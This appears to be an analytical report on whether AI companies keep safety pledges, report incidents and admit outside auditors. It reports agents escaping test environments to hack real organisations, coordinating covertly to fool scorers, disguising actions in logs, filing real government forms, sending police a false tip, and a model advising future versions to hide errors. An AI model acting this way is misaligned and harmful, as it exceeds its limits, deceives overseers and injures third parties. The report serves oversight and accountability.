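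Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the results as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. That fits what happened to the promises to pause, but the overall grades are a poor measure of it because they combine promises with benchmark scores, research and company structure. Anthropic, for example, kept its C+ while weakening its best-known commitment.

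The ranking of the companies is more convincing than their letter grades. Reviewers brought strong views, and one of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". A different panel might have given Anthropic a B or a D, but it would probably still have put Anthropic above Mistral. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing have little to do with a company's own precautions. Companies score on one by answering the institute's survey, and on the other by endorsing an open letter, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Google DeepMind complained about an earlier edition, in July 2025, that its safety work went well beyond what the index captured.

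The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic measure of openness, ranks the companies quite differently. It scores developers on 100 indicators covering the data, labour and computing power behind a model, its capabilities and risks, and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers began asking companies to submit information directly, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had made some indicators more demanding and changed the set of companies, so the fall may overstate how much more secretive companies became. IBM came first in 2025 with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14. Yet xAI had published the safety framework it promised in Seoul and IBM had not, so a high score does not mean that a company has explained what would make it hold a model back.

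### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing system card

Averages don't show the disputes over what a promise meant. One began on 25 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a system card. Google had promised in its White House commitments to publish a report, including safety evaluations, with every significant new public release. Google said that this release was experimental and meant to collect feedback, that it had already tested the model internally, and that it would publish the documents when the model became generally available. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller technical report in June.

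In August sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

Google kept its promise late by eventually publishing the report. Its defence depends on calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", a word that described the company's plans for the model better than the public's exposure to it, since paying subscribers could use it from the first day. In aviation, owners of experimental aircraft may not carry paying passengers in them. Even a three-week delay mattered, because a report on a model's dangers is most useful to outsiders before people start relying on the model.

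### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said that over four years it would dedicate to this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured. Ten months later both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never come close to its 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

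OpenAI replied that summer in a letter to US senators. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company had always meant the 20 per cent for safety work across the company, not for one team. The original announcement leaves some room for this reading, because it promised the computing power to a problem rather than to a team. But the problem was controlling superhuman AI, which is much narrower than safety work in general. General safety work could include, for example, filters that stop a chatbot from giving medical misinformation.

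The pledge was also much smaller than it sounded, because a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 is a fixed amount. If the company's total grew tenfold over the four years, that amount would be 2 per cent of the new total. OpenAI has never published the figures outsiders would need to check either version of the promise. The best evidence therefore comes from the people who were supposed to receive the computing power, and they said they did not get enough.

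### Early access for the UK's institute

The British government held the first of these AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced there that leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to do the testing.

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the large developers had not given the UK institute access before release. Google DeepMind had allowed some access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Companies also worried about having to satisfy a separate institute in every country. Two months later Anthropic gave the UK institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and OpenAI let the UK and US institutes test its o1 model before releasing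 the full version that December.

These companies therefore did something like what Sunak had announced, but mostly not in the first several months. This is less clearly a broken promise than the missing Seoul frameworks, because the summit's written statement was general and no company had published a commitment specifying which models it would hand over, how early, or with what kind of access. The difficulties Clark described were also real, though the companies knew about them when they agreed. A new institute needed staff, secure equipment and tests worth running, and developers often finish a model only shortly before they release it.

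### Disclosure and conduct

Most of the scores depend on what companies choose to publish, and a company may behave better than its documents suggest. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and for help with cyberattacks but did not disclose the results. It can therefore earn little credit for those tests. Only one of the eight White House commitments required companies to publish anything. A developer with excellent security might also say little about it to avoid helping thieves.

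A company may also behave worse than its documents suggest. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, even if the company did other things that contradicted it. They gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, announced that its members had shared information about threats and vulnerabilities, as they had agreed to do the year before. The Forum did not say which members had done so or what kinds of incident they had shared.

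The objection that these scores measure disclosure is strongest for security. Even there, at least one company met each of the three indicators without obviously endangering itself, so the eleven companies that scored zero could probably have disclosed something. The objection is much weaker where companies had promised to publish information. OpenAI, the top scorer, lost points because it had not adequately reported its main model's limitations or suitable uses, information that would help customers but be of little use to a thief.

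Testing the models directly does not depend on what companies disclose. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that the start-up Gray Swan launched in late 2026 to measure how models behave as agents. One test looks for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 per cent of cases, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. The rate was 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

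This broadly agrees with the Safety Index, which also puts OpenAI and Anthropic first, but another test gives a different order. Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to read. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, following the instructions only 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks. An open model from Nvidia did worst, at 94.3 per cent. Gray Swan published this result although it is developing new benchmarks with Nvidia. Tests like these can show that a model is easy to manipulate, but not whether its developer protects the weights, shares information with governments or gives its safety researchers enough computing power. Checking those promises would require someone to inspect the company itself.

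### Vague promises and precise ones

The White House scores do not show that companies kept vague promises more often than precise ones, even though almost anything can count as keeping a vague promise. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for "empowering" their trust and safety teams, and no company earned the one for helping citizens to understand AI. Scores for precise promises also varied widely. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, but only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect insider threats.

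How burdensome a promise was seems to explain these results better than how it was worded. All 16 companies joined a forum, which required almost nothing of them, and reported what their models can do, which helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing confidential information with the government, which meant letting officials test their models. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had to invent their own criteria for the vague promises, and a more generous team could have awarded more points.

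Wording more clearly affects whether anyone can prove that a company broke a promise. METR can name the companies that missed the deadline for a safety framework, but nobody can show that a company failed to "advance privacy", because any company can offer some example of having done so. A list of broken promises will therefore contain mostly precise ones, even if companies keep those as often as vague ones, and a developer that makes specific commitments risks more embarrassment than one that makes general ones. OpenAI's 20 per cent commitment looked precise because it contained a number, but the company didn't specify what counted as safety work or how anyone would measure it.

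Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had fulfilled them, and that each company report its progress, for example after six months. This would require very little effort from a willing company and would let the public distinguish a company that tried and failed from one that did nothing.

A company can change even a precisely worded promise. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed these bans and sought defence work. They did not break the bans in secret, and there are serious arguments for helping a democratic country's armed forces. But outsiders can't rely much on a ban that lasts only until the company wants the business. Anthropic's narrower limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons count for more, because it lost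 the Pentagon's business by keeping them.

Even those limits are hard for the company to check. According to the Future of Life Institute, reporters pressed Amodei about the possible role of Anthropic's model in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the model, but that this did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

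Meta has made a newer promise that will be easier to verify. In its latest framework, it commits to publishing a specification of how each frontier model should behave, including whether the model accepts being shut down, and then releasing test results on how well the model complies. When the institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, Meta had released its Muse Spark model but not the specification.

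## Do AI companies report and investigate their accidents?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases in which their agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. That count comes from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar column by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. His tally including other documented cases is probably over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party.

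The table gives four dates for the main cases. A dash marks a date without a reliable source.

| Accident | Event | Developer detects it | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | About 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents breach an Australian Medicare portal | — | — | 84 days after the breach | By October 2026 |
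| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | April 2026 onwards | After 23 July | Week of 27 July, for at least two of the three | 30 July |
| Anthropic's model files 20 US visa forms | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September 2026 | 8 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Google's Gemini causes a breach | May 2026 | — | — | About four months later |
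| Meta's agents take unauthorised actions | — | — | — | By October 2026 |

The most serious cases began as tests of hacking skill. OpenAI's agents were supposed to attack practice targets in a closed environment, but they escaped it and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models were taking similar tests run by an outside evaluator, Irregular. A letter to Amodei from 22 members of Congress (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) repeats the company's explanation that a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they had no internet access. According to CyberScoop, the three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. One recognised that the targets were real and continued, one concluded despite these signs that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped.

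The cases that Anthropic disclosed in October were milder. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 applications, none of which the department processed. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the partisan site PJ Media, cites a department official who dated 19 of them to August 2025. If that is right, Anthropic took more than a year to notice. Another model made up a witness's account of an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police through their website, where a spam filter caught it before any detective saw it.

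### Who noticed first

Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI knew it was involved. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. During an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. Hugging Face already had, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were the attackers.

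OpenAI had earlier warnings. Its own technical report describes unexpected communication among agents in May and an outage in early July, after agents had compromised an internal system. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. One internal team saw the agents communicating in late May, but nobody explained its significance to people higher in the company, according to a second letter to Amodei, by Casar (2026). In 1974, United Airlines' warning about the approach to Dulles likewise never reached the pilots at other airlines who needed it.

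Anthropic found its break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one. It began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and by then the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. According to Casar, nothing in the company's answers suggests that its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. CyberScoop reports that two of the three affected organisations were unaware until Anthropic contacted them. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* says Anthropic had still not contacted one of the organisations at the time of publication.

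If Anthropic had kept quiet, most of these victims might never have known. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) within about a week of starting its review, and urged other developers to search their records too. The company then extended its search to tests in which it had deliberately given models internet access, and this turned up most of the October cases. It considered none of them as severe as the break-ins. Searching old records for one's own accidents is a better sign of will than admitting to one that a victim has already announced. Still, the timing suggests that pressure played a part, since the search began in the week when the whole industry was facing questions about OpenAI's breach.

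Outsiders found other cases. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of its tests. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person in charge. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian report, says the research lab Transluce recorded a crude, failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI. OpenAI itself reported unintended contact with the Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites.

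Pilots usually know when they have made a mistake, and plane crashes are obvious. But an AI developer running hundreds of thousands of tests may not know that one of them reached someone else's server. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs. AI companies therefore have to search for their accidents before they can report them, which aviation's rules never had to require.

### What the law required

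In most of these cases, it is hard to find a law that required the developer to tell the public. In its September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the AI governance think tank GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, government evaluators and companies that rogue agents had breached. Because several jurisdictions already had reporting rules at the time, GovAI concludes that the rules have important gaps.

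California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The likely reason is how the state's law, SB 53, defines a "critical safety incident". Most of its categories require a death, a bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and only where the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents could break into another company without meeting any of these conditions. Under a comparable threshold in aviation, an airline would not have had to report a jet that landed on the wrong runway and stopped short of another aircraft.

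European rules reached further. OpenAI notified the EU's authorities about the breach, but the EU does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. GovAI makes seven recommendations to close the gaps in the American and European rules:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
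3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell reliably which agent, and whose, took an action.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by trying out safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences of reporting.
7. Require developers to plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

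The second recommendation matters most for the accidents of 2026, because the developers said they happened during training and testing. A rule that applied only to products on sale would have missed them. The fourth recommendation is less familiar from aviation, where aircraft display their registration. A company that finds an intruder in its system may be unable to tell that it is an AI agent, or whose agent it is.

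On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its second set of cases, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said companies must notify affected parties and deal with incidents involving their models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The force called this "not optional", but PJ Media reports that it named no penalty for companies that fail to report. Hoefer recounts that a few days later the force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to design a reporting process. Anthropic had already told the agencies and briefed the White House, so this order did not force its disclosure.

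### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI asked for an outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They agreed the terms on 29 July and published their report four weeks later, on the same day as OpenAI's own. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of a model for the analysis, which they estimated was worth roughly $400,000.

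Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked, although they realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in quickly.

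A press release would have been unlikely to reveal some of these findings, such as that the agents had divided up the work, with a few assigning jobs to hundreds of others, and that some agents risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the rest. OpenAI let the investigators read the agents' private reasoning as well as their actions, and twice invited them back when the first data was incomplete. The investigators had planned two days on site and stayed six. OpenAI made a real concession by opening more than a thousand unredacted records to people who would publish what they found, which no law required it to do.

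OpenAI nevertheless set the scope of the inquiry. The investigators could answer only seven questions, one of which the company had added, about events from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all their data came from 7 July or later, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the last week of that period. They could not look into the agents' communication during training in May or the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The terms also excluded the questions of whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, how far the break-in went, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the company's planned remedies would work.

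The table compares the inquiry with one by the NTSB.

| | Hugging Face inquiry | NTSB inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Start | OpenAI's invitation | The board's legal duty |
| Scope | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI | Whatever the board thinks relevant |
| Access | Records that OpenAI supplied, and talks with nine of its researchers | Wreckage, flight recorders, company records and witnesses |
| Powers | Requests only | Can compel evidence but not changes |
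| Time | Six days on site, four weeks to publication | Usually a year or more |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | The board decides what its report says |

The investigators could not run the internal research model that made up about 95 per cent of the attackers. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so records by looking for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit, the investigators received a broader set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test how complete this set was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board during the main week.

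The investigators also changed the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in places in response to OpenAI's comments. They had kept the right to say whether the company had removed anything important, and they reported no such removals beyond those noted in the text. One note marks missing context about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. These notes are a useful safeguard because readers at least know where something is missing. In an NTSB inquiry, by contrast, the companies take no part in the analysis.

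Some of the records were unreliable because the agents had disguised their actions. Aviation has never had to deal with this problem, since a crew cannot rewrite the flight recorder during a flight. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained disguised actions. Every case they found was small and easy to spot, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people, but a more skilful disguise would have been harder to detect.

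The three investigators also could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5 per cent of the attackers had run on. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made errors that the investigators missed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were studying. Wijk and colleagues spot-checked what they could, but they were unable to rule out that the model had lied to them. They say they could not have done the inquiry in six days without AI.

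Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, concludes that the inquiry was "not exactly a complete study". It quotes Greenblatt's admission that outputs from the AI helpers were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The investigators call their answers preliminary, so the criticism applies less to them than to anyone who presents six days' work on the breach as final. METR itself had called for much more in a post published before the inquiry's report. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and to judge whether a developer's remedies address the cause. It conceded that this could take weeks or months, and saw a narrower first inquiry as a way to establish basic facts sooner. Aviation investigators similarly publish preliminary findings long before they determine a probable cause.

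Anthropic also agreed to work with METR on a review of its three break-ins. In the meantime, its own analysis had classed them as failures of test equipment and operations, on the grounds that the models believed the internet around them was simulated. The members of Congress replied that the evidence for this belief was mostly what the models had written in their reasoning, and that Anthropic's own research had found such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had checked using other methods. In September Anthropic published a reassessment in which it tested newer models in a simulation of one of the incidents. They took harmful actions much less often than the original model had, but still at rates the company called concerning.

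A company has an interest in blaming a wrongly connected network, which is cheaper to fix than a model that attacks strangers. Anthropic's explanation may be right, but Casar complains that the company withheld the logs and did not fully answer most of the lawmakers' questions, including how often its models had left their permitted environments in the past year. Individual members of Congress cannot compel a reply. The NTSB can demand such records, which is one reason people accept its explanation of a crash more readily than the airline's.

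### A confidential exchange for incidents

Companies outside the small group of frontier developers made the most explicit attempt to copy aviation's reporting system. On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, announced a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. OpenAI had harmed one of the drafters a month earlier. The named contributors belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 100 members according to Cybersecurity Dive.

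SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, make sure affected organisations hear about them, look for recurring failures and publish advice. It could also publish ready-made tests and detection rules for other companies. Under the plan, no single vendor or part of the industry would control it. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes deadlines for members, such as 72 hours to notify customers and 90 days to give an update on their repairs. The draft would also require a company to report an incident even if it had believed its test environment was simulated, which was the explanation Anthropic had given a few days before.

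Several notices in the first table would have missed a 72-hour deadline. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police after it found the false tip, and Australia waited 84 days after the Medicare breach. But such a deadline would presumably start when a company discovers an incident, so it would not have shortened the 72 days that the false tip went unnoticed.

SAFE's organisers cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as their model, but they describe it loosely. The Linux Foundation presents it as a system for responding to flight accidents, and Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that it could draw on data from flight recorders. NASA leaves accidents to the NTSB, whereas SAFE would be a single company-run body handling both accidents and near misses.

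SAFE would also lack the limited immunity that the FAA gives pilots who report. Even if members keep reports secret among themselves, a private exchange cannot stop a regulator from imposing a fine or a court from ordering it to hand over a report. The Linux Foundation says that SAFE would respect existing legal duties, so members would keep all the liability they have now. The alliance later moved from Nvidia to the Linux Foundation so that no single vendor would steer it. Techzine's report on the move still described only what SAFE was expected to do.

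### Control incidents and near misses

Federal agencies supplied the shared definition of an accident that the draft exchange needed. On 16 October the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, published ten voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. The document uses the term "SI control incidents" because the Trump administration calls advanced AI "super intelligence".

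A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task or on human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a hostile message tricks an agent into deleting files, for example, the agencies do not count the deletion as a control incident. A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

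This definition is far broader than California's because it doesn't require harm to an outsider. The visa forms look like a control incident to Hoefer, since the model left a practice environment for a live government process. The messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in May would probably qualify too, because the company had meant to keep the agents apart. If OpenAI had reported the messages to anyone then, other developers could have checked their own tests six weeks before the break-in.

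Several of the practices address weaknesses that came to light over the summer. The agencies say operators should keep time-stamped logs that agents cannot reach or alter, and preserve the model and its test environment after an incident. People should verify the key facts with help from models outside the family that caused the incident. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the GPT-5.6 Sol helpers came from the same family. Before restarting, the operator should replay the incident to check whether the new controls would catch it. The agencies also ask companies to notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, and to share information about incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA once they have met any legal duty to report.

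The Mitiga executive argues in TechRadar that the practices neglect victims, because the document is written mainly for organisations that train or test agents and none of the victims was doing so when it was hit. He is right that it offers a hospital or police force little help in spotting a stray agent. But developers who follow it would warn third parties and give them timelines and transcripts, so the larger weakness is that developers may ignore it. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to update its main guidance for AI and study what incident reports should contain.

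### What candour costs

Lawyers summarising the practices in National Law Review warn that courts and insurers are likely to use them as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, even if they are voluntary. They note that the document does not cover legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, and advise companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate to preserve it. This is sound advice for a company that expects to be sued, but it works against the purpose of an incident report, because engineers elsewhere cannot learn from a report that the company keeps privileged.

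Anthropic's experience in August shows how disclosing an incident can lead to demands for more detail. The company had volunteered that one of its models tried and failed to obtain real money. Lawmakers then sent 17 numbered questions, many with several parts, including how the model had tried and how close it had come. Most of the questions drew on details that Anthropic had chosen to publish. Such questions are a proper part of democratic oversight, but an executive deciding how much to disclose next time could reasonably conclude that a shorter account would have drawn fewer of them.

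Aviation-style immunity would help with some of this. An engineer who discovers that a test machine was wrongly connected to the internet could be protected, as pilots are, for promptly telling an outside body, even if managers would rather wait. At OpenAI, such a channel might have been most useful in late May, when a team had seen something odd and nobody above it had grasped what it meant. A confidential report would have brought the observation to people with no product to launch. But the channel would have helped only if the team suspected the matter was serious, and it may not have suspected that.

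The scheme would not have covered the break-ins themselves, because pilots' immunity does not extend to accidents. Aviation protects accident inquiries with a different rule. American courts may not admit the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a civil suit for damages, although lawyers can use the facts its staff collected. A similar rule for AI would let investigators write frankly about causes without deciding the victims' lawsuits, but frontier AI has no official investigator whose conclusions the law could protect.

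Confidentiality would also be harder to provide. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report and leave a description that fits thousands of flights. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and fewer run tens of thousands of agents at once on tests of hacking skill. Anyone in the industry could have guessed who wrote an anonymous report about the Hugging Face breach. An exchange could withhold identifying details, but other developers often need those details most.

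A safe harbour could also protect careless developers, much as the FAA complained in 1979 that immunity protected careless pilots. One compromise might be to waive fines when an AI developer promptly reports an inadvertent incident, while leaving victims free to claim compensation. Congress or a state could deny the waiver to a developer that had ignored earlier warnings or had the same accident twice.

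Pilots agreed to report their mistakes in exchange for a waiver of penalties because the FAA could otherwise fine them or suspend their certificates. California did not require a developer to report the Hugging Face breach, and the White House has not said what it would do to a developer that failed to report one. Until a regulator can penalise AI companies for not reporting, an offer to waive fines gives them very little reason to report frankly.

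## Do AI companies let outsiders check their work?

OpenAI chose to let in the outsiders who studied the Hugging Face break-in, and they arrived after the damage was done. Aviation authorities examine an aircraft design before it carries passengers, and the manufacturer cannot refuse. To offer similar assurance, an AI developer would have to let outsiders in while nothing seemed wrong, show them information it would rather keep private, and let them publish what they found.

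### What a real check needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published six months before the break-in, describes what a serious check would involve. An auditor would use a developer's unpublished information to verify its claims about safety and security and to compare its practices with the relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues think that publishing more would not be enough, since many of the details are legitimately secret and only an expert can interpret them.

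Auditors have to be independent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want a waiting period for people who move between the industry and audit firms. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on a way to pay for audits that doesn't leave auditors dependent on the companies they audit.

Auditors also need broad access, including to the internal workings of models, the training process, records of who decided what, and how the company divides its computing power. Seeing OpenAI's split could have settled the argument over whether it gave its safety researchers the fifth of its computing power that it had promised. Auditors would interview staff and choose their own criteria. They would look at the whole company, because a model can do harm without being released to the public. The company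 could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The conclusions would come with conditions for when they expire, because a change to a model can make an audit misleading within days or weeks.

The paper proposes four levels of assurance, based on how much confidence an audit can give. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This was the highest level anyone in AI was reaching in January 2026. At level 2, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody yet knows how to do an audit at level 3 or 4.

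Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which assess AI companies. They know this work better than almost anyone, but their organisations would gain from more demand for it.

### Why the finished model is too late

Most outside testing has taken place after a developer finished a model and shortly before its public release. El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad* explains that this leaves too little time to detect a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, and misses any dangerous use inside the company. Apollo Research, which specialises in finding deceptive behaviour in models, has therefore asked for the same access as an employee, including training data and records of earlier tests.

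A finished model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, a collection of its policy work, calls this ability evaluation awareness. A model that could deceive people and recognise tests might appear harmless to an evaluator, then act differently with customers. An evaluator who can only send the model questions has little chance of detecting this, but one who can read the training records may be able to see whether the developer's rewards encouraged the model to deceive.

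While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. To its credit, OpenAI found and published this itself. An outsider with only a few days to test the finished product might have missed the behavior.

The UK AI Security Institute has also argued for testing models at intervals throughout their lives, for example when a model still in training overtakes the best earlier ones, or when a developer gives a released model new tools. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, because most of the attackers ran on an internal research model, which tests limited to products about to be released would not have covered.

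### Outside checks before the pledge

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had already let outsiders check some of their work. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments could confirm its safety claims and protect it against blind spots. According to its list of publications, METR reviewed the methods OpenAI used to test its openly released models, and tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release.

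Anthropic had gone further in one respect by letting METR criticise Anthropic's accounts of risk. In October 2025, METR published a review of the company's pilot report on sabotage by its models. METR (2026) reviewed another of Anthropic's risk reports in May 2026, on the danger of models automating AI research. It issued two versions of that review, the second anticipating changes to Anthropic's public report, and explained how they differed. The practice began about nine months before the accidents became public, so it is better evidence of will than anything either company did in the autumn.

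Some of these checks found faults. In March 2026 a METR employee finished a three-week attempt to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Both companies let the outsiders say publicly that their attacks had worked.

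In the broadest exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between March and June 2026, along with private information such as how they used those models (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge. Within weeks, OpenAI's agents did something close to this.

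### Anthropic lets in a partner, then a critic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access to its models, records and staff. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, using the phrase "employee-like access".

Six days later, Anthropic became the first to act when it named the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic said it was still working out the details.

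Accenture was a strange choice for a first inspector because it already did business with Anthropic. The two companies had announced a partnership in December 2025 and ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for its work, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. On the day the choice was announced, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make an embedded evaluator independent. They wrote that, at a minimum, no frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator's rewards should not depend on its findings. Accenture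 appears to fail the condition about other business.

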